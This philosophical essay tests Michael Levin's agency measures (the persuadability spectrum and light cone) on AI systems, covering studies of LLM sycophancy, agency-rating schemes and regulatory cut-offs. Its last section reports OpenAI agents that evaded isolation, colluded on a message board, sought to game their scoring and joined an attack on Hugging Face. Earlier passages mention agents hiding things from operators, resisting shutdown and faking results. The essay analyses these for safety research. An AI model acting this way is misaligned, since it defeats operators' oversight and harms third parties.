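Language models are a harder case for the spectrum because three of its tools work on them. Developers can directly alter some of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They can also train the model with rewards, which adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. And anyone can type a sentence into the prompt.

For most everyday purposes, typing a request to a language model has the highest ratio of results to effort, the measure Levin uses to compare interventions. Someone who wants an answer in French only has to ask for it, and needs to know French but nothing about neural networks. By this measure, a language model would sit near the right-hand end of the persuadability spectrum, close to people.

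The model's place on the spectrum changes if the result has to last. A request in a prompt may affect only one conversation, so a company that wants the model to answer millions of customers politely might do better to train it. That would put the model near the dog. Its place depends on the task, as in the case of the surgeon and the psychoanalyst, and Levin can accept this.

Levin can't so easily place a system at the right-hand end just because words are the best tool for influencing it. Asking a language model to reply in French is giving it an instruction, like "lamp on", even though the model can follow vastly more instructions than the lamp. At the far right, the listener must do more than respond to a signal, because an argument has to change its "motivation, planning, values, and commitment". If words were the most efficient way to influence a system but the quality of the reasons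 made no difference, the efficiency rule would put it beside a person, while the distinction between signals and arguments would put it much further left.

We can test this distinction by putting a flaw in the argument's reasoning. If the system responds to the reasoning, the flaw should weaken the effect. If the words only trigger a response, the flawed argument should work about as well as a good one, and an argument may not even be necessary.

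### Insistence and reasons

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) gave language models the same counterargument in two settings. In one, the user presented it in reply to the model's answer. In the other, the model judged the competing answers neutrally. All the models except GPT-4o-mini were more likely to adopt the counterargument when it came from the user. The reasons were the same, so the difference must come from something else, such as a tendency to give way to whoever is speaking.

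In the same experiments, models changed their answers more often when the user's rebuttal contained more reasoning, even if the reasoning was flawed. They switched 56.1% of the time with the fullest rebuttals. A casual, assertive challenge could make them switch considerably more often, so here a confident tone had more effect than an argument.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), nine models answered difficult multiple-choice questions and then received three rounds of appeals that used seven persuasion techniques. Some appeals argued for the right answer and others for a wrong one. After three rounds of misleading appeals, GPT-4o, the best of the nine, kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases.

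*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to persuade GPT-4o that the official language of the Royal Society of British Artists is Thai. A long list of plausible points worked better than appeals to experts at Oxford and Cambridge. The list mentioned the rich history of Thai, the inspiration artists might find in its script, and possible sponsorship from Thai companies. These might be reasons for the society to adopt Thai, but they are not evidence that it has. In this case, the number of points seems to have mattered more than their relevance.

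GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much more capable models have replaced it, so these figures don't describe today's best systems. But they show that a system can be very easy to influence with words and still be bad at telling good reasons from poor ones.

People aren't perfect judges of arguments either. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared how models and people responded to the same kind of persuasion, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

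*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which model and human agree and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. If chance alone produced agreement half the time, this would mean that they agreed in only 54% to 59% of cases.

The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and surface formatting, and less to emotional appeals and assertive language. Since people are at the right-hand end of the spectrum, being swayed by assertive language can't by itself exclude a system from that end.

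### A score for sensitivity to reasons

A cleaner test would use pairs of arguments for the same conclusion, one sound and one with a hidden flaw, matched for length and tone. It should use questions the model can't already answer. Otherwise the model might accept the sound argument only because it knew the conclusion was true.

Researchers who test hearing have solved a similar problem. Someone who claims to hear a faint tone on every trial will catch all the real tones, but this doesn't mean they have good ears. The researchers therefore also count how often the person reports a tone when there is none. For arguments, let *H* be the share of sound arguments that a system accepts and *F* the share of unsound ones. Its sensitivity is then

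*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The figures in the table are invented.

| Listener | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushover | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Easily persuaded | 84% | 50% | 1 |
| Stubborn | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| Careful | 84% | 16% | 2 |

A pushover changes its mind because someone argues with it, whatever the arguments are. It is no better or worse than a stubborn listener at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, although it changes its mind much more often.

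A high score still wouldn't be enough to place a system at the far right of the spectrum, because Levin's condition is that the argument changes what the listener values and plans to do. A proof-checking program accepts valid mathematical proofs and rejects invalid ones almost without error, but no proof changes its goals. Switching an answer on a multiple-choice test doesn't meet the condition either. A researcher could test whether a model meets it by persuading the model of a general point in one task, such as the need to check its sources, and seeing whether it behaves differently in later tasks where nobody mentions the point.

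### Agents that resist persuasion

In an interview, Levin said that systems become easier to reprogram toward the right of the spectrum. Resistance to persuasion is a problem for this claim. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, cites earlier findings that larger models, and models designed to reason, are harder to persuade. If ease of persuasion measured agency, these models would be less agentic than the smaller ones, and a judge who ignored irrelevant pleading would rank below one who was swayed by it. Ease of persuasion would be zero for a clock, peak around gullible people, and fall again for careful thinkers.

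Levin's best reply is that the spectrum ranks systems by the kind of tool that works, not by how often it works. A careful judge may reject nine arguments out of ten, but a good argument is still the best way to change the judge's mind. Similarly, the careful listener in the table accepts far fewer arguments in total than the pushover but has a much higher score. To make this reply, Levin would have to give up the remark about reprogramming or limit it to cases where the intervener has good reasons to offer.

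A prisoner of conscience is a harder case for the efficiency rule. Suppose the prisoner refuses to sign a false confession, and no argument, bribe or threat makes any difference. The guards can still move the prisoner's hand across the page by force. Since only physical manipulation works for this task, as with a clock, the rule puts the prisoner at the far left of the persuadability spectrum. Yet most people would consider the refusal an unusually strong exercise of agency.

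Levin could avoid this result by placing a system on the spectrum according to how it responds across many tasks instead of one. The same prisoner might change their mind about a book after talking to a cellmate, or quit smoking on medical advice. This approach fits the highest-level definition on the Tufts page, but not the efficiency definition, which gives the wrong answer here.

### Making a system easier to persuade

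A system's persuadability may also change while its goals seem to stay the same. A developer could reward a language model for sticking to its answers, or for agreeing with users, without changing anything else it does. A much smaller change can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues found that every model became more resistant to persuasion when it observed a listener in the third person instead of playing the listener in the first person. This change of grammatical person seems unlikely to have affected how much agency the models had.

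Part of the solution is to measure sensitivity instead of counting changed answers. Training that made a model more stubborn toward all arguments alike would move it from the second row of the table to the third but leave its score at 1. If training raised the score, the model would have become better at judging arguments, as education is supposed to make people, and it is reasonable to count that as a real change.

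Levin could add that a real change in goals may not be obvious. Perhaps a model that abandons correct answers to agree with users has acquired the goal of pleasing them. *Challenging the Evaluator* found that models gave way to an argument more often when a user made it than when they judged it neutrally, which fits this idea. But the result fits equally well with a simple habit of backing down after an objection. An experimenter could test this by having the user say beforehand that they want a model that stands its ground, so that backing down would displease them. The model should then hold firm if it has the goal of pleasing the user, but still give way if it has only the habit.

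### What the intervener knows

Which tool works best also depends on what the person using it knows. Someone who has discovered that GPT-4o can be persuaded by long lists of points would say that words are the best way to influence it. Another person, who has tried only appeals to authority, might conclude that words don't work and retrain the model instead. They would put the same model at different positions on the spectrum, though both applied the rule correctly.

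The best reply is that success tells us more about a system than failure does. A trainer who fails to teach a pigeon to recognise dancing may just be bad at it, but if another trainer succeeds and has ruled out simpler explanations, then pigeons can learn to recognise dancing, even if other observers have no idea how to train one. Researchers could therefore record the most demanding tool that anyone has used successfully on a system. This record could only move to the right along the spectrum as they learned more, and it would be a minimum estimate of the system's agency, because a better intervener might later succeed with a more demanding tool.

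A record of which tools work at all would make placements much easier to compare, but it would also replace Levin's rule, because Levin asks which tool works most efficiently. The pigeon's placement would stay the same even if neural control one day became more efficient than training. The record would also separate what an intervention reveals about a system's capacities from how convenient the intervention is to use, whereas a single ratio combines the two.

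For the 2024 bachelor's thesis *Exploring the TAME Framework*, Jiske de Vries interviewed AI researchers, roboticists and biomedical engineers to find out whether Levin's framework offers sound guidelines for their work. Such interviews can show whether practitioners find the ideas helpful, though one student project can't settle the matter for three fields. Testing whether the spectrum gives repeatable results would instead require several engineers to place the same robot on it independently.

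## Whether the measures give AI safety a usable yardstick

A government that wants stricter rules for more agentic AI systems has to know which systems are more agentic. A company deciding how closely to supervise a new model has the same problem. Both could use a measure that applies to very different systems and gives the same result no matter who uses it. Levin designed his measures to compare very different systems, though mainly with biology in mind.

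### The case for applying them to AI

Testers can ask how large a system's goals are and which tools change its behaviour, whatever the system's design or material. By contrast, a rule written for language models would miss the most agentic systems if developers moved to another design, and it might not cover a robot or a mixture of living neurons and electronics.

Both measures also treat agency as a matter of degree, so safeguards can be graded too. Regulators could require more supervision as a model's agency increases, without settling whether it is "really" an agent.

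Levin wants experiments to decide where a system belongs on the persuadability spectrum, which is useful for AI because descriptions of AI systems are often unreliable. A developer may exaggerate what a product can do on its own, and training may lead a language model to generate statements that it has no goals. If the model keeps reaching the same result after testers have blocked several routes to it, those statements are weak evidence that it has no goals.

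People who disagree about whether a model is conscious can still agree on whether it resumes a task after an interruption. Making a safety rule depend on a theory of consciousness might delay it for a very long time.

Pezzulo and Levin extend the light cone to machines. They think even simple sorting algorithms can show some flexibility, for example by working around defects, but they don't call every computation intelligent. A few lines of code that step through a list of numbers may have no flexibility at all, and they want experiments to test whether it has any. They write that the tools for such experiments "must be developed".

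Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, have used these ideas. The essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* draws on Levin's 2022 paper and applies his graded, experimental approach to AI systems. Hallgren (2026) starts from Dennett and reaches a similar position in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, which treats talk of agency as a compressed description that people choose because it predicts well in a particular context.

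Emmett Shear's company Softmax studies how AI agents could come to share goals with one another and with people. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, states that "Intelligence, agency, intention, awareness are all a matter of degree." It describes a body as a group of cells whose "we" becomes an "I", with goals that are not just the sum of the cells' goals. This is very close to Levin's account of Selves, although the statement doesn't mention him or his measures.

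Shear came closer to describing a test in a podcast conversation, The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* To learn what matters to an AI system, he would look for states that it keeps returning to, at every scale of space and time. He would then look for further layers built on these, such as responding to whether things are getting too hot as well as to the heat itself. He would want to find six layers before seriously considering a system to be a thinking being somewhat like a human. He was sure language models lack them, because their attention spans are too short.

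Shear's search for revisited states resembles the light cone, but he uses it to judge what a system feels, which Levin's measures do not settle. He presented it as a theoretical procedure and gave no results. His remark about attention spans also looks weaker now that models can complete tasks that take a person a week.

Nobody seems to have built a test that places AI systems on the light cone or the persuadability spectrum, let alone shown that two teams using it would agree. Few people work on related questions. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff, including those at Softmax, work on alignment above and below the level of a single AI system.

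### A profile with four scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a scheme that is easier to use. They rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. At level 2 a person has to be ready to take over at any time, and at level 5 nobody oversees the system.
- Efficacy is the power to change the surroundings, adjusted for how much those surroundings matter to people.
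- Goal complexity runs from one goal with a direct route to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order. Level 5 is for systems that can also generate goals of their own.
- Generality is the range of tasks that the system can do.

They read efficacy from a grid. Let *i* be the system's impact on its environment (1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive). Let *j* be the type of environment (1 for a simulation, 2 for a world it can influence only through people, 3 for the physical world). The values in the grid follow the formula

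*E* = *i* + *j* − 1

except that a system that can only observe scores 0. A robot with a few simple movements therefore scores 3, the same as a program with complete control of a simulated world.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scheme to AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), two language models, and Waymo's self-driving car. Much more capable models have since replaced those two language models, but the profiles in the table still show how the scheme works.

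| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores are informed judgements rather than measurements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that choosing and validating a metric for each dimension remains "a significant undertaking". One metric they suggest for goal complexity is the time a person would need for the same task, the idea behind METR's time horizon. For efficacy they suggest empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it senses later.

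The profile includes the system's surroundings and the supervision it receives, which Levin's measures leave out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. Both might pursue the same goal for the same client and respond to the same instructions, so they could score the same on Levin's measures, but the second needs more oversight. Because a model's profile can change whenever someone gives it new tools, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want each deployment reassessed regularly.

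Levin's measures also add to the profile how far a goal extends, which goal complexity leaves out. Goal complexity depends on the number of steps and choices on the way to a goal. A thermostat for the whole Earth would have an enormous cone and a goal complexity of 1, while a program that worked out a fair holiday rota for one office would have a small cone and a much higher goal complexity.

The profile also doesn't score how a system's behavior can be changed. Autonomy covers whether someone supervises the system, but not whether the supervision works. Two AI agents could have identical profiles even though one stops when its operator tells it to and the other looks for a way around the instruction. Placing them on the persuadability spectrum would at least require someone to try changing their behavior.

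### Four systems on both measures

A household thermostat, a chess program, a chat model without tools and a long-running coding agent show how the two measures would work in practice. The placements are illustrative and do not come from a published study.

The thermostat's largest goal is the current temperature of one room, which an observer can confirm by opening a window. Turning the dial is the easiest way to change what it does.

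The chess program's largest goal is to win the game in progress. If its opponent blocks one line of attack, the program finds another, but it pursues nothing after the game. A developer can make it play differently by changing its settings or, if it learned by playing against itself, by retraining it, but nobody can argue it out of a bad move. It belongs somewhere between the thermostat and the dog on the spectrum.

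The largest goal clearly evident in the chat model's behaviour is to give a good answer in the present conversation. It can write about food prices in the next century, but that doesn't show that it is working to affect them. *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* points out that such a model can tell earlier exchanges from later ones only within a chat session, where it receives the earlier replies as text. Some products now carry notes from one conversation to the next, which extends the model's memory but not necessarily the reach of its goals. Asking is usually the best way to change what the model does, so Levin's efficiency rule places it near people on the persuadability spectrum. However, experiments on persuasion leave it unclear how far models respond to good reasons.

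A coding agent is typically a language model with tools and software that lets it keep working. Its largest goal may be to have a finished program several days from now. METR's long tasks provide some evidence for this. Better evidence would be if someone damaged the half-finished program and the agent repaired it without a new instruction. The easiest way to redirect the agent is still to ask it to do something else.

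| System | Largest goal it clearly works toward | How far ahead the goal lies | Most efficient way to change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature of one room | It corrects only the present error | Turning the dial |
| Chess program | Winning the present game | Up to the end of the game | Changing its settings or retraining it |
| Chat model without tools | A good answer | Up to the end of the conversation | Asking |
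| Long-running coding agent | A working program | Days | Asking |

Both measures put the thermostat at the bottom and the coding agent at the top, or level with the top. They differ on the chess program and the chat model. The spectrum puts the chat model far ahead, but their light cones are similar in length, and the chess program's could easily be longer. If it played one move a day by correspondence, its goal would be months away, although the program would be the same. The width of its cone is also hard to settle, because a chessboard inside a computer has no size in metres.

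The disagreement about the chat model and the coding agent matters more for safety. Both systems might contain the same language model. Giving the model tools and more time extends its cone from one conversation to several days, but the best way to influence it stays the same, so both systems are at the same point on the spectrum. A regulator who relied on the spectrum alone would not notice when a model went from answering questions to running software on a company's computers.

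The example also helps in judging the criticism that Levin's measures are too liberal. The thermostat's score is very low, so a rule that applies only to high scores would never affect it. *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* counts as agents neural networks, the chips they run on, and even whole series of models, such as the one from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Calling a chip an agent likewise does no harm if its score is negligible. A series of models is a harder case because it lasts for years, which someone might mistake for having a long-term goal.

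The more serious problem is that the measures don't distinguish between systems at the top of the scale. Suppose two companies sell coding agents that both work for days and take instructions in plain English. One admits when it can't finish a task, while the other fakes the result. Both would have the same entry in the table, so the measures could correctly rank them above simpler systems without showing which is safer.

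### Choosing a cut-off

A graded measure can trigger a legal duty only if someone chooses a cut-off. If each system has several scores, someone also has to decide which ones count. The next table lists invented rules and shows which of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems each would cover.

| Rule for strict oversight | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| Efficacy of at least 4 | Waymo car |
| Generality of at least 3 | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
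| Goal complexity of at least 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, Waymo car |
| Every score at least 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |

Adding the scores together wouldn't remove the choice, because the levels are only ranks, and we can't assume that going from 3 to 4 in autonomy is worth as much as going from 3 to 4 in generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid a single cut-off by matching safeguards to each dimension. For example, they would monitor more autonomous systems more closely, and use better methods of checking an agent's work as its goals become more complex.

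Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, do want ceilings on agency, which they compare to emission standards. Developers would have to stop at the ceiling. Boddy and Joseph propose scoring agents built on language models for preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation, and goal persistence. They would estimate each score with a probe, a simple program trained to read the model's internal activity, and use a second probe to adjust it. If *h* is the activity in one layer of the model and *v* is the direction in which activity shifts as, say, persistence increases, the adjustment is

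*h* → *h* + *αv*

A controller changes *α* until the reading reaches a target between −1 and 1. An AI system that runs critical infrastructure might be set high for persistence and low for rigidity and independence.

If this worked, the reading would depend much less on the tester's skill than a placement on the persuadability spectrum does. But Boddy and Joseph accept that their approach still needs empirical validation. A probe might also detect something that accompanies persistence in its training examples, such as long answers, rather than persistence itself.

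Boddy and Joseph's scheme conflicts with the spectrum over rigid preferences. They treat these as a sign of greater agency, whereas Levin has said that systems become easier to reprogram toward the right-hand, higher-agency end of the spectrum. Training a model to ignore every argument would raise its agency on their scheme but lower it on Levin's, if we take his remark literally. Whether the model was legal could therefore depend on the choice of scheme.

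Where a cut-off should lie also depends on the cost of mistakes. Let *p*(*s*) be the chance that a system with score *s* causes a disaster if nobody inspects it, *L* the loss from the disaster, and *C* the cost of an inspection that would prevent it. Inspection is worth the money if

*p*(*s*) × *L* > *C*

If the disaster would cost $1 billion and the inspection costs $1 million, the cut-off belongs at the score where the chance of disaster, *p*(*s*), passes 1 in 1,000. To find that score, regulators need to know how *p*(*s*) changes with agency. No one appears to have such figures for the cone or the spectrum, and if the chance hardly changes, a cut-off based on agency would be little use.

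### Agency and danger

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats cognitive capability and agency as separate properties and concludes that neither is a general measure of danger. A fairly limited system can have serious consequences if it is very widely used or has a critical job. For example, a faulty controller in a chemical plant could kill people even though its only goal is to control the temperature of one tank. Someone who spends a career trying to stabilise world food prices has a much larger goal and may do only good.

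There is still reason to expect the light cone to track one kind of danger. An agent whose goal lies weeks ahead has a reason to avoid shutdown until then, to keep any money or computers it may need, and to hide whatever its operators would stop. A chat model that is only trying to finish an answer has little reason to do any of this. But the strength of these reasons depends on the goal's content as well as its size. An agent whose long-term goal included stopping on request would have less reason to resist shutdown.

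Shear argues that power can be dangerous without agency. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that an extremely powerful tool is dangerous if nobody can control it, and also if someone can, because no individual is wise enough to use that much power. His example was the atomic bomb, which has no goals and so would score zero on a measure of agency. Shear concluded that the only good outcome is an AI that cares about people. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind disagreed. He thought even an AI more capable than people could remain a tool.

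Efficacy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a loose proxy for an agent's causal power, is closer to what a safety regulator needs. A single efficacy score can still mislead. ChatGPT-3.5 scores only 2 as a stand-alone model, but bad medical advice from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could harm far more people than one badly driven car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that such widespread use raises efficacy dramatically.

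Openness to persuasion can make an agent safer or more dangerous, depending on who persuades it. If an operator points out that a coding agent's plan would delete customers' records and the agent changes its plan, that is the kind of correction safety researchers want to be possible. But if a stranger can talk the same agent into handing over the records, its openness is a weakness. Both cases would count as successes under Levin's ratio of results to effort.

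A more useful test would separately measure *c*, the chance that an agent accepts a justified correction from its operator, and *m*, the chance that it gives in to manipulation by someone else. An agent with *c* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.9 is easier to influence than one with *c* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.1, but much less safe.

### The group of agents in July 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in a way nobody had planned. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

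OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many of them looked for a general way to get a passing score on tasks they could not do. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

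To count as a Self in Levin's sense, the group would need goals, memories and responses to reward that belong to it as a whole. The evidence is strongest for a shared goal. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the rest could learn from the results, and the group reached several milestones. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached them, even if it had run for a very long time. But the agents that recruited volunteers often looked for those with little budget left, so some of the sacrifices were small.

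The group also had its own memory. Agents that arrived late could use what earlier ones had discovered, and some information reached the board after the agents responsible for it had stopped running.

The evidence about reward is weaker. When one agent made progress against Hugging Face, hundreds of others dropped what they were doing and joined in. The group may have learned from success, but the same thing would happen if each agent read about the progress and decided for itself. The scoring applied to individual agents, and the findings don't show that rewarding or penalizing the group as a whole changed its behavior.

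The members of this group also knew much more about its goal than cells know about a limb, and they discussed the shared project in words. When it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all work assignments, and many agents passed parts of their work to others. The agents developed rules for sharing equipment, though these sometimes broke down into conflict. The group looks more like a company than a body. Levin and Resnik accept that companies can be agents, so the group could still be a Self, but the ordinary idea of an organisation explains its behaviour about as well.

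A better test of a Self is whether it restores itself after damage, as a salamander's leg does. By the morning of 12 July, many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified in the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped significantly. If the remaining agents had replaced the coordinators and carried on, that would have been a good reason to say the goal belonged to the group.

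The drop is only weak evidence against a Self, because the attack had produced little that would help fool the scorer, and a group with a single purpose might have given up too. Pezzulo and Levin say the cones of collectives can shrink or fragment, so Levin could say this Self existed for a few days and then dissolved. But if both survival and collapse are compatible with a Self, he would have to say in advance what result would count against one.

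The incident is also relevant to Softmax's plans. Softmax hopes that small groups of AI agents with shared goals will form larger, more capable agents, and that repeating this will eventually produce AI aligned with people. In *Alignment first, intelligence later*, Chris Lakin, whose research Softmax has funded, describes the company's simulations, in which simple virtual agents settle into stable roles that support the group. A reader objected in a comment that such a group might come to see humans as parasites rather than as part of the whole.

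OpenAI's agents showed how cooperation among AI agents can work against people. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Here, an agent that listened to its operators but not to other agents would have been safer than one open to both.

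An evaluator who tested these agents one at a time could have missed what they would do together. A legal ceiling on each system's agency would have the same gap, because 1,200 agents could all be below it. Levin's framework handles this better because it gives a group and each of its members a separate cone, but an evaluator can't use it to tell when a group is about to form.

Researchers could study this safely in closed simulations like Softmax's. They could let a group of agents settle on a shared goal, remove the coordinators, and record whether the others take over their work. In some runs, they could make the goal worthless before removing anyone, to see whether the group gives up because it has lost its coordinators or because it no longer has a reason to continue.
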